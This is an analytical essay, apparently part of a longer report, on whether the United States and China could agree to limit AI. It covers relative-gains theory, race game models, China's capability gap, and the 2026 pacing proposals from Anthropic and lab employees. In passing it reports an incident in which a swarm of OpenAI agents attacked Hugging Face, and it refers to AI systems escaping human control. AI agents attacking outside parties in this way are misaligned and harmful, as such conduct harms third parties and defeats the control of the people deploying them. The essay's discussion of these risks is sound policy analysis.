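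China has little reason to accept a freeze that preserves the American lead if it expects to catch up. If it expected to fall further behind, it would have a reason to accept, but the United States would then expect to pull further ahead and have less reason to offer a freeze. Trump said in August that the United States was leading China in AI "by a lot," according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says the US leads the AI race with China*. Such a freeze appeals to both governments only if each is pessimistic about its own prospects, or if both fear AI more than they fear each other.

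In 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under the control of an international authority. The United States would have given up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949. The two countries first agreed to numerical limits on nuclear missiles in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

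The Montreal Protocol let countries that were behind increase their use of CFCs, which Washington could accept because the additional CFCs did not threaten it. An equivalent AI treaty would let China approach the American level before limits applied, which the chip controls are meant to prevent. If the controls succeed, China will find a treaty harder to accept. The controls could still help produce a treaty if Washington offered to relax them in return for limits that both sides could check.

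### What would count as a change in the American position

Trump's words are weak evidence, because he called fears of AI a hoax in September and welcomed guardrails in November. New chip rules would not show a change either, and nor would another voluntary accord. Some actions would:

- The United States proposes a numerical limit that applies to American companies as well as Chinese ones, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a model.
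- It offers to ease chip controls in exchange for Chinese limits, which would mean that the lead itself had become negotiable.
- Congress passes mandatory limits over a veto, or with the president's signature. Companies would then have the same reason as CFC producers to want foreign competitors under the same rules.

The first of these would matter most, because it would commit the United States to restraining its own AI. The third would be a law rather than a treaty position, but in 1987 the prospect of such a law helped to produce a treaty position.

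A president can settle policy quickly, as Reagan did on CFCs against the advice of most of his cabinet. But Reagan was choosing between options for a draft that governments had already negotiated, and the United States and China have no comparable draft limiting AI.

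## Why is cooperation harder when states compare their gains?

A state may refuse an agreement that would leave it better off if it expects a rival to gain more and use the difference against it. Political scientists call what a state gets from an agreement its absolute gain, and what it gets compared with a rival its relative gain. In the 1980s and 1990s they argued over how much relative gains matter, mostly with trade and nuclear weapons in mind. Their work explains why Washington might turn down limits on AI that would make Americans safer. They also identified conditions under which relative gains hinder cooperation less, and some of these may hold between the United States and China.

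### Why security is harder than trade

In 1984 the political scientist Charles Lipson, in *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs*, asked why governments cooperate so much more on economic matters than on military ones. He thought anarchy, the absence of a world government that can enforce promises, could not fully explain failed cooperation, as was commonly argued, because governments have cooperated extensively on trade under the same anarchy. He attributed the difference to the harm a broken promise can do. A country loses some sales when a trading partner breaks a promise and can raise its own tariffs in reply, but it may get little warning when a military rival does so and may be unable to respond at all.

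Lipson cited political scientist Robert Jervis's rule that cooperation has the best chance when a state "will not suffer greatly if others exploit it" but will be badly hurt over time if cooperation breaks down. Lipson thought such situations were more common in economic affairs. The ozone treaty fits the rule. Illegal CFC-11 production in China did other countries little harm, whereas the collapse of the treaty would have damaged everyone's health. A collapse of AI limits might also harm everyone, but a government that expects AI to decide wars would suffer greatly if its rival cheated.

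Fear can also make agreement harder. Lipson observed that as Washington and Moscow each grew more afraid of a surprise nuclear strike, cooperation on strategic weapons became more difficult "precisely when it is most needed."

### Grieco's formula

Four years later, Joseph Grieco (1988) argued in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* that states worry about partners who cheat and also about partners who keep their word but gain more from cooperating. Realists such as Grieco hold that states must put their own security first because nobody else will protect them. He was answering liberal institutionalists such as Robert Keohane and Robert Axelrod, who accepted that anarchy makes cooperation difficult but thought international institutions could often overcome the difficulty. He relied on the realist Kenneth Waltz, who had written that insecure states must ask "Who will gain more?", since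 a state that gets two-thirds of the benefit could use its extra share to damage or destroy the other.

Grieco described states as "defensive positionalists," meaning that all states fear falling behind, not that all of them want to be ahead. American AI policy mixes the two motives, since Trump both warns of falling behind China and seeks dominance.

He expressed the idea in a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

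*V* is the state's own gain from an agreement, *W* is its partner's gain, and *k* measures how much the state minds a gap between them. *U* is the value the state puts on the agreement after accounting for the gap. If *k* is zero, the state considers only its own gain. Grieco compared *k* to the term in Lewis Richardson's mathematical model of arms races that measures how strongly one state feels it must match another's weapons. According to Grieco, *k* is always above zero, even between allies, but it varies with the relationship.

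The table applies the formula to two imaginary agreements. All the figures are invented.

| | Lesser gain (V) | Greater gain (W) | Value to the lesser gainer (U) | Lesser gainer refuses if k is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI limit | 1, to the leading state | 4, to the follower | 1 − 3k | 1/3 |
| Ozone limit | 6 | 10 | 6 − 4k | 1.5 |

With AI, both states benefit from a lower risk of accidents, but the leader gives up the chance to extend its lead, while the follower no longer has to worry about that lead growing. With ozone, the lesser gainer might be a country that sells more CFCs or one whose people are less prone to skin cancer. The gap in gains is 4 for ozone and 3 for AI, but the ozone agreement can withstand far more suspicion because the lesser gainer gets much more from it. The lesser gainer rejects an agreement once its suspicion exceeds V / (W − V), its own gain divided by the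 gap.

The value of *k* should also differ between the two treaties. It is probably close to zero for an ozone treaty, because protecting citizens from skin cancer doesn't help a government coerce other states. It should be higher for an AI treaty, which affects capabilities that governments believe they can use against each other.

In *Neo-institutional realism* (1992), R. H. Lieshout pointed out that the formula does not match Grieco's description of it. Grieco wrote that a state will stay out of an arrangement, or leave it, if it thinks its partners are gaining more, even if its own gains are large. But suppose a state expects to gain 25 and its partner 60, with *k* at 0.7. The formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is positive, so the state cooperates. Lieshout considered this a defect in the formula, but the formula fits the ozone treaty better than Grieco's description does, because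 every country joined even though they cannot all have gained equally.

Grieco's examples came mainly from economic relations between friendly countries. Plans for a European monetary union broke down between 1972 and 1976, and the studies he cited blamed fears in Britain, France, Ireland and Italy that they were carrying too much of the burden while West Germany gained too much. Norway opposed a Nordic trade arrangement until it became more confident of getting a fair share of the gains from trade with Sweden. These cases suggest that states compare gains even when nobody expects a war. They are not conclusive, because a government that complains about its burden may simply think that the arrangement leaves it worse off.

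Grieco deliberately tested his theory on economic relations between rich, friendly countries, where it is least likely to hold, so support there counts for more. He noted that his institutionalist opponents would do best to look for evidence in military dealings between the Cold War blocs. An AI treaty between Washington and Beijing would be similar evidence for institutionalism. Failure to reach one would tell us less, because it is likely under both theories.

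### How many rivals there are

Duncan Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that states might seek relative gains, but found that this impedes cooperation when there are two states and matters much less as the number of competitors grows.

Extending the AI example shows why. Suppose the leading state compares itself with the average of several equally important rivals, but only one of them, the follower, joins the agreement. The leader still gains 1 and the follower 4, while the other rivals gain nothing.

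| Rivals the leader cares about | Its gaps with them | Average gap | Refuses if k is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 3, −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3, −1, −1 | 1/3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3, −1, −1, −1 | 0 | no limit |

A leader that cooperates with one rival loses ground to that rival but gains ground on all the others. With four rivals, these effects cancel out. A state that refused to cooperate would also risk the others making the agreement without it.

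In 1987 there were several large producers of CFCs, so no country compared itself with a single rival. AI is much closer to Snidal's two-state case. American and Chinese companies make most of the leading models, and American officials usually mention China when they defend their AI policy. Other countries matter, including those that make advanced chips or the machines that produce them, but many are American allies, and Washington would hardly mind if they gained from a treaty.

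If more countries built leading models, relative gains would probably matter less, but cheating would be harder to spot. Lieshout argued that cooperation is easier in groups small enough for members to notice when one of them does not do its part. Two states therefore have the strongest reason to compare their gains and the best chance of watching each other. It isn't obvious which effect is larger for AI.

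Snidal also found that relative gains hinder cooperation much less if the original situation was not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. The ozone problem may not have been a prisoner's dilemma for the United States. White House economists had estimated the benefits of the first steps at about 100 times the costs. Since the United States accounted for about a third of the world's CFCs, it might have gained roughly a third of those benefits by cutting alone, or some 30 times the costs. This calculation is crude, because foreign producers might have replaced part of the American cut and American companies would have objected to bearing the costs alone. But it suggests that Washington had little temptation to cheat that a rivalry could have made worse.

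This question is harder to answer for AI because it depends on what a government expects from a race. A government convinced that racing will cause a disaster does not want to race even if its rival does, but one that expects to control its own systems wants to race. Concern about relative gains strengthens that desire.

### Whether gains can be turned into force

Grieco's formula takes *k* as given. Robert Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, tried to explain where it comes from. He thought that realists had included a concern about gaps in states' preferences and that institutionalists had left it out. His model instead traced that concern to the constraints a state faces, above all whether others can profitably use force.

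In a simplified example, again with invented numbers, two states each hold half of something worth 100. If they fight, the winner takes everything, and at equal strength each has a 50% chance of winning. Each point that one state gains from an agreement beyond what the other gains raises its chance of winning by 5 percentage points. If it gains 3 points more, its chance rises to 65%, so it can expect 65 from a war, minus its losses from fighting, compared with the 50 it already has. War benefits it only if those losses are less than 15.

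The weaker state can accept the agreement and ignore the gap if war would cost 20, but it should refuse if war would cost 10, even though it cares only about what it ends up with. Its preferences are the same in both cases, and only the cost of war differs.

According to *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's blog post, Powell went further in 1994, arguing that scholars had mistaken an effect for a cause. In his view, a state's security environment, including whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, explains how much it worries about relative gains. The post also argues that evidence could not settle the original debate, because each side was defending an assumption about what states want.

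Powell's approach is more useful for AI than asking whether governments "really" pursue relative gains, because it focuses on what a lead in AI would let a country do and what the country would lose by doing it. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so an all-out war would be enormously destructive, and a faster-growing economy would not make it worth fighting. On this reasoning, Washington could tolerate a treaty that gave China a larger share of the ordinary commercial benefits of AI.

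A lead in AI could still give a state a military advantage in two ways. AI might make war less risky by weakening nuclear deterrence, though nobody has shown that it can. It could also help in conflicts well short of nuclear war, such as cyber attacks or a struggle over Taiwan. The evidence for this is better, but after the war with Iran it is uncertain how much a lead in AI would help even there.

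Halons had military value, but in Powell's terms an advantage in them was almost impossible to turn into force. A treaty covering only uses of AI that are similarly hard to turn into force, such as medical diagnosis, should meet little resistance on these grounds, but it would leave out the systems that worry people most.

### Side payments

When gains are unequal, the state that gains more can compensate the other with what economists call a side payment. If the follower in the AI example transfers 1.5 of its gain to the leader, each has 2.5. The gap disappears, and both should accept whatever the value of *k*. A smaller payment is enough if the leader is less suspicious. With *k* at 1, for example, the leader agrees once it receives two-thirds of a point. Under the formula, some division of the gains is always acceptable to both states if the total is positive and they can divide it freely.

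Grieco himself listed side payments that worked. Italy and Ireland received special subsidies when they joined the European Monetary System. Sweden offered most of the money for a Nordic development bank that would largely finance Norwegian industry. West Germany ran programmes to offset the foreign exchange the United States spent on stationing troops there. Lipson described payment by a third country, the United States, which made trade concessions to several European states so that they would let Japan into the world trade system. The ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund also made payments, but not to correct a gap in power.

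All of these payments were between countries that were allies or at least not enemies, and most were in money. In an AI treaty, the follower would have to compensate the leader with something the leader considered strategic. China might offer access to its market or to the minerals it processes, and the treaty's limits could also compensate the leader by allowing it somewhat more computing power. But China would be making these concessions to secure an agreement under which it remained behind. If Beijing also has a high *k*, it will want to be compensated for the remaining gap.

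Some bargaining theorists would call this the real problem. The blog post, drawing on the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner, argues that any good important enough to fight over is divisible, and that a larger share for one side always means a smaller share for the other. It cites the 1993 agreement in which China and India reaffirmed the existing line along their disputed border. Relations improved afterward, but India had still accepted less than it wanted. An AI treaty that gave each country a share of the world's permitted computing power would create the same trade-off between countries as a border settlement.

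The argument does not apply to every good, though. Countries could not divide the ozone layer into shares, although they did haggle over quotas for the chemicals that damaged it. A lower risk of an AI disaster is similar, because one country can benefit from it without leaving less for others.

### Repeated dealings

Institutionalists also argue that governments cooperate more when they expect to deal with each other again. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Axelrod showed that a player who cooperates at first and then copies the other side's last move can make cooperation last, as long as both sides care enough about the future. He measured this with *w*, the weight a player gives to the next round compared with the present one. If there is no next round, *w* is zero and a player always does better by cheating.

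The temptation ratio τ = (T − R) / (R − P), from the payoffs for cheating (*T*), mutual cooperation (*R*) and mutual cheating (*P*), tells us how large *w* must be. Suppose that each side cooperates until the other cheats and then never cooperates again. Cheating then brings an extra T − R once and costs R − P in every later round, so cooperation holds if

w ≥ τ / (1 + τ).

Under Grieco's formula, this condition is harder to meet because a cheating state also values the gap between its own payoff and the victim's (*S*), which raises τ by k(T − S) / (R − P). The next table uses the earlier examples' payoffs, with R at 10 and P at 0, and adds invented losses for the victim of 1 for ozone and 40 for weapons. It uses the same *k* for both treaties, although *k* should be lower for ozone.

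| | τ if k = 0 | Smallest workable w | τ if k = 0.5 | Smallest workable w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone treaty (T = 11, S = −1) | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.7 | 0.41 |
| Weapons treaty (T = 40, S = −40) | 3 | 0.75 | 7 | 0.88 |

A government would break the ozone treaty only if it cared very little about the future, but it will keep the weapons treaty only if it values next year's result almost as much as this year's. Slow detection makes the weapons treaty even harder to keep. If *k* is zero but the victim takes four rounds to notice a violation, the smallest workable *w* rises from 0.75 to about 0.93. The weapons treaty therefore depends heavily on inspection, which has to be fast as well as accurate.

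The institutionalist argument also requires that the victim of cheating be able to retaliate. The blog post objects by comparing states to the mafia, where the loser may not survive to play again. Once one side can eliminate the other, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. The same applies to AI if a secret project could produce a decisive lead before anyone noticed. If rivals catch up within a few months, as they often have, both sides can expect many more rounds and the argument is much stronger.

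Even a long future has a drawback, because states that expect an agreement to last for decades have more reason to hold out for better terms at the start.

Keohane and Lisa Martin wrote in 1995 that institutions can also provide information, make commitments more credible and "reduce transaction costs." The blog post accepts this but argues that they did not explain these effects much better than realists had explained the effects of anarchy. In the ozone case the explanation is fairly clear, because yearly reports and expert panels supplied the information and members knew they would meet again. An AI institution could do similar work, but the table suggests that rivals would ask much more of it.

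### Whether a shared catastrophe shrinks the gap

Lieshout's main criticism was that Grieco ignored the status quo. A state should compare an agreement with what will happen without one. It may hate that an ally will gain far more from an alliance but still join if the alternative is "certain destruction" by a common enemy.

Some people believe that AI itself is such an enemy. Suppose that a treaty lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, and that each country values avoiding the catastrophe at 800. The treaty is then worth an extra 8 to each country, which raises the leader's gain from 1 to 9 and the follower's from 4 to 12. The gap is still 3, but the leader now refuses only if *k* exceeds 3, nine times the previous limit. A shared danger therefore makes both countries more willing to accept the same gap.

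If the treaty reduced the risk by only a tenth of a point, the extra gain would be 0.8 and the leader would refuse once *k* passed 0.6. If the leader's officials put the risk at zero, the limit would stay at one-third, whatever scientists or Chinese officials believed. Trump thinks the danger is exaggerated, so by his estimate reducing the risk adds little to the gain.

A large enough danger turns the game into Chicken, which Lieshout mentions. Two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face, but each would rather swerve alone than crash. Similarly, if unrestrained competition in AI is likely to end in disaster, mutual racing is the worst outcome, and even a one-sided pause may be better. In the weapons example, lowering *P* from 0 to −100 cuts τ from 3 to about 0.3. But in Chicken each driver tries to convince the other that he will not turn, so a government might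 exaggerate its willingness to race even if it privately feared the result.

The danger may also be unequal. Losing control of a powerful AI system could harm everyone, but an attack on power grids would hurt some countries more than others. A treaty against unequal risks could widen the gap in gains between states.

### What nobody can measure yet

The formula needs three numbers, and for AI all of them are guesses. A government's own gain, *V*, depends on how likely an accident is, which experts disagree widely about, and on how much economic growth the government would give up. The rival's gain, *W*, is even harder to estimate, since China publishes no detailed account of its military spending on AI and Washington cannot know how fast Chinese companies would improve without limits. An American official who overestimates China's prospects will also underestimate how much a treaty would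 benefit the United States.

Nobody observes *k* directly, but a state's decisions put limits on it. If a state accepts an agreement, *k* must be below V / (W − V), and if it refuses because it fears the gap, *k* must be above that value. Trump's offer to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to some Chinese customers suggests that he does not reject every deal that strengthens China, and the later rule on remote access suggests that his tolerance has limits. Neither decision gives an exact figure, because officials disagreed about how much the chips were worth to China.

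Some refusals to cooperate have little to do with relative gains. The gap in gains from the non-binding Paris declaration on AI must have been close to zero, so *k* could hardly have affected the administration's refusal to sign it. Dislike of international rules is a more likely explanation, and neither side payments nor better inspection would remove that dislike.

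## How does fear of falling behind drive the United States and China?

Two governments can both prefer a slower, safer AI competition and still race, because each fears slowing down alone. Whether the United States and China are in this position depends largely on what their leaders believe about the value of a lead and the danger of a race. Most of the 2026 calls to slow development of the most advanced AI came from American companies and their employees, and China's likely response limited what they could propose.

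### The security dilemma

Grieco's formula measures how much a state minds a rival's larger gain, and fear alone can make a state mind a great deal. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained that fear spreads because many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer "decrease the security of others," who then respond in kind. States have few precautions that threaten no one. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same ships could raid any coast. When Germany built a fleet, the British saw it as a weapon aimed at them and often overlooked how their own navy looked to the Germans.

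The American chip controls have a similar effect. Washington says they protect its lead. Because the United States can cut China off from a technology it needs, Beijing funds a Chinese chip industry, which gives American officials another reason to tighten the controls.

Jervis thought the fear of being exploited drove the security dilemma more than anything else. A state that can survive being cheated can wait for clear evidence, but a vulnerable one has to react to the first ambiguous sign. Americans disagreed about how vulnerable they were when they debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, whereas supporters thought such a lead would make catastrophe almost certain.

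Officials who don't notice the security dilemma make it worse. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told a Senate committee that only a country planning aggression had reason to fear the new NATO treaty. By that reasoning, any Soviet objection proved that Moscow was aggressive. A British army memorandum of 1903 on railways near the Persian-Afghan border compared the outcomes if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, but left out the possibility that neither would.

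Recognising the security dilemma also carries a risk, because leaders may mistake an ambitious rival for a frightened one. Many British leaders in the 1930s took Hitler for an insecure ruler with limited grievances, and Jervis thought the resulting policy helped destroy Europe. An American president cannot use the theory to determine whether China's leaders are frightened or ambitious.

According to Jervis, the security dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive forces look different from offensive ones. The second condition is hard to meet with AI, because the same model can be used for attack or defence.

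### The race as a game

Suppose the United States and China each choose either to restrain AI development or to race. Using invented payoffs, each gets 4 if both restrain, and a country that restrains while the other races gets 0. The table shows different values for the other two payoffs, which are for racing while the other restrains and for both racing.

| Payoff for racing alone | Payoff when both race | Best choice |
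|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | Race, whatever the other side does |
| 3 | 2 | Restrain if the other side is at least two-thirds likely to restrain |
| 1 | −1 | Restrain, whatever the other side does |

The first row is the prisoner's dilemma. The second is the game that Jervis called the Stag Hunt, after hunters who can trap a stag together but go hungry if one of them runs off after a rabbit. Both sides like mutual restraint best, but each needs to trust the other to hold back. If *p* is the chance that the other side restrains itself, restraint yields 4*p* on average and racing yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is therefore the better choice only when *p* is above two-thirds.

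A government in the third row would rather let its rival race alone than join in, so restraint is always its better choice. Few leaders would say that about a military rival. Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's comment, quoted in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, that if China took the lead "nothing else would matter" both belong in the first row. One government in that row is enough to make both race. If American leaders believe the first row and Chinese leaders believe the second, the Americans will race and the Chinese, knowing this, will race too.

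*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuller model of two countries, which The New Indian Express summarises. The model has four inputs: the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. The outcomes include versions of all three rows, plus a fourth called Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the country behind sprints to overtake it. The newspaper reports that Subversion ends when the country behind comes to fear a catastrophe more, but that cutting its chip supply does not end it. If that is right, Washington could gain more by sharing evidence of danger with Beijing than its present policy assumes.

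The table also treats *p* as fixed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing to artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most tasks) makes opponents more likely to race. Suppose China is 70% likely to restrain if the United States does, but only 10% likely if the United States races. Even with the first row's payoffs, American restraint is then worth 2.8 on average (0.7 × 4) and racing only 2.3 (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 2). Restraint has this advantage only if China can see what the United States has chosen, and if Washington can start racing again when China doesn't reciprocate. Nobody knows whether American restraint would change Chinese behaviour that much.

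### Does a bigger danger stop a race?

The usual argument for racing is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that assumption and argue that it makes the race self-defeating. A state that cares about survival and expects its rival to gain such an advantage has reason to take drastic action first, so the race raises the risk of war between great powers. It also raises the risk that the winner will lose control of the system. Even if the winner keeps control, so much power may undermine its own democracy. They conclude that the United States and China face a "trust dilemma" (the second row of the table) and that cooperation is achievable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

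*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a gloomier conclusion from similar premises. Economists usually expect competitors to delay a risky investment when a mistake would do great harm. In this paper's model, coming second is also harmful, and competitors may race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be.

The table helps to reconcile the two papers. If the danger subtracts 3 from every outcome in the first row in which anyone races, the payoff is 2 for racing alone, −1 when both race, and −3 for restraining against a racer. Each country now prefers mutual restraint to racing alone, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a Stag Hunt. Restraint is better if the other side is at least 50% likely to restrain, and if the loss is 30 instead of 3, a 6.5% chance is enough. But against a rival that is certain to race, racing remains better by 2 however large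 the loss, because one country's restraint does not prevent the catastrophe. A larger shared danger therefore reduces how much trust the two countries need, but it can't make restraint the better choice if they have none. Only a danger that grows when a second country joins the race would do that. A leader who considers the danger small, as Trump does, still faces the payoffs in the first row.

### How far behind is China?

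ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are about six or seven months behind American ones. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead. Both estimates reduce many abilities to one number, but a country can lag further in cyber operations than in writing software.

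The gap between American and Chinese AI is surprisingly small given China's shortage of chips. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports an estimate, cited by Anthropic, that Huawei will supply only 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. Anthropic attributes China's progress partly to smuggled chips and rented foreign data centres. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese companies also benefit from following, because they can train on the outputs of American models (distillation), copy methods that American companies have already proved, and read their research. It estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without these advantages.

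Because of this dependence, the United States would lose less by holding back. If American companies delayed each new model by an extra six months, Chinese companies would have nothing new to copy for about that long. Limits on computing power would shrink American companies' lead but probably not erase it, because each advance needs several times as much computing power as the last. If a step takes ten times as much, a company that gives up half its computing power loses only about three-tenths of a step. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate its companies without an agreement with China. In the game, a smaller loss means that the payoff for restraining while the rival races is greater than 0. If that payoff were 1 in the second row, a government would need to be only half sure that its rival would restrain itself.

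Measuring the gap too precisely could add to the risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, found that teams can become more dangerous when they know more about each other's progress. In their model, as described in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.

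In a simple model of a race, two teams have capabilities that could each be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each team considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster. If both know both capabilities, the weaker team drops all safety, and the stronger one keeps only as much as its lead allows, so a lead of 0.1 means a 90% chance of disaster. The average lead of one-third makes the average chance two-thirds. If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose a safety level of one-half, because cutting further would always add danger but only sometimes change who wins. The chance of disaster then falls to one-half.

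Jervis thought that inspection could ease the security dilemma when each side is willing to cooperate if the other does. This is compatible with the idea that knowing a rival's progress can speed up a race. Confirming that a rival is keeping to a limit builds trust, while learning that an unrestrained rival is three months behind gives a country a reason to hurry.

### What China says it wants

Chinese official documents emphasize spreading AI more than being first to superintelligence. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of intelligent devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. This resembles Ding's account of how countries gain power from general-purpose technologies. But the 2017 national plan also aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and an American official can easily read that as a plan to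 win.

Beijing presents itself abroad as the champion of countries with little AI. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI, and a 2024 Foreign Ministry plan promises help "for good and for all." In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. The Daily Jagran reports that Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that unequal access could create "new historical injustices," and that he later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies.

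Open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, suit a country that is slightly behind. They attract users who would otherwise pay American companies, and they give other governments a reason to resist American rules. They would also make an agreement harder to enforce, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

China's military documents put less emphasis on restraint than its diplomacy does. The 2019 defence white paper says that intelligent warfare is "on the horizon," and Xi Jinping's report to the 2022 Communist Party congress called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, by contrast, asks major powers to be prudent about military AI. American policy is similarly mixed, so neither country's diplomatic statements do much to reassure the other.

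Chinese officials acknowledge the dangers. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that a driver without working brakes cannot safely accelerate. The 2023 initiative says that AI should always remain under human control. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, China's standards agency and internet regulator also want AI monitored because it may escape human control.

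Two newspapers owned by the Chinese Communist Party nevertheless rejected the American call for a slower pace. China Daily called it a coordinated move to "blunt China's AI advance," please investors and win favourable policy at home. It added that a global safety framework that excludes China "is not quite global." The Global Times accused the call's backers of trying to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony," according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But China Daily also said the two countries should cooperate on dangers that neither could manage alone, and it welcomed their planned dialogue on AI safety.

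### Is the race partly a product of rhetoric?

If beliefs decide which game the two countries are playing, the way people describe the competition can change the game. In a 2018 paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of a race is risky even if no race exists, because it can make conflict more likely and encourage developers to neglect safety. They suggested that researchers describe AI in ways that encourage cooperation.

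Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the evidence did not show China racing the United States to superintelligence, and that American claims of such a race could start one. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper he co-wrote, adds that companies had a commercial motive to promote the idea. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion while the idea was taking hold, and Scale AI, which prepares training data, received a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022.

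Other critics object to how Anthropic describes China. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and that their advantage in computing power lets them do so, provided they don't help China catch up. Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, disputes the idea that the next two years will settle the contest, noting that Amodei once expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027 and that the date has since moved to 2028. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination, and how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming lead that Amodei wants. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* accuses Amodei of ignoring the security dilemma altogether.

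In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, Falcucci cites a study finding that describing adversaries negatively makes the public less willing to cooperate with them against a common threat. He acknowledges that the study did not cover political leaders.

The rivalry is real, though the critics are right that companies gain from race rhetoric. China funds military AI, and its companies are only months behind. Even Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. The National Institute for Public Policy argues that China gains from slowing everyone else down while trying to speed up. Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence that Chinese leaders were not racing in 2025 is harder to apply to 2026, because they could have changed their minds now that AI is starting to speed up its own development. The debate over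 rhetoric gives Americans reason to check what China is doing before assuming the worst, but little reason to trust that China is holding back.

### The calls for pacing in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that a temporary pause could give safety research time to catch up. DigiconAsia reports that they thought a pause was workable only if several major companies in different countries acted together. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* quotes the company's main worry, that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead."

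In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' problem in the same terms as the rivalry between states, since any company that slowed down alone would risk falling behind. The signatories said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of AI development, according to Fortune (2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a blog post, points out that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. American researchers could start designing the tools without China, but slowing all frontier development would require Chinese companies to take part.

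Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, wanted to begin sooner. He argued that AI had started to speed up its own development, and he cited the July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. An extra year or two, he thought, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. His second essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed on 30 November and proposed principles for a law. The proposals depend on China to different degrees:

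| Proposal | Who has to act | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company | Companies, one by one | None |
| Shared safety standards and limits on pace | Companies and governments in democracies | Need not join, but must be far enough behind |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build the next one | US Congress | Need not join, but must be far enough behind |
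| Coordination with authoritarian governments | The United States and China | Must agree and comply |

According to The New Indian Express, the last proposal has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Only the higher levels would limit AI progress. Amodei also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, so he supports restrictions on chips and distillation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that his proposed law would come with chip controls and limits on China's remote use of data centres.

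The delays are short compared with the lead. Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, about a fifth of the gap that ChinaTalk estimates. If companies produced two much more capable models a year and a 90-day wait delayed each successor by the full 90 days, the United States would lose about six months a year. A lead of six or seven months would then last little more than a year if China kept its pace. That is close to a worst case, because other research would continue during the wait and Chinese companies would have fewer American advances to copy.

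Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the delays are far too short. Anthropic's own waiting period is only 14 days, and he wants companies to stop. By contrast, Freedom Bunker reports that Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, objected that rules written for companies with large legal teams would protect those companies from competitors, and that Amodei had not explained who would control the regulators.

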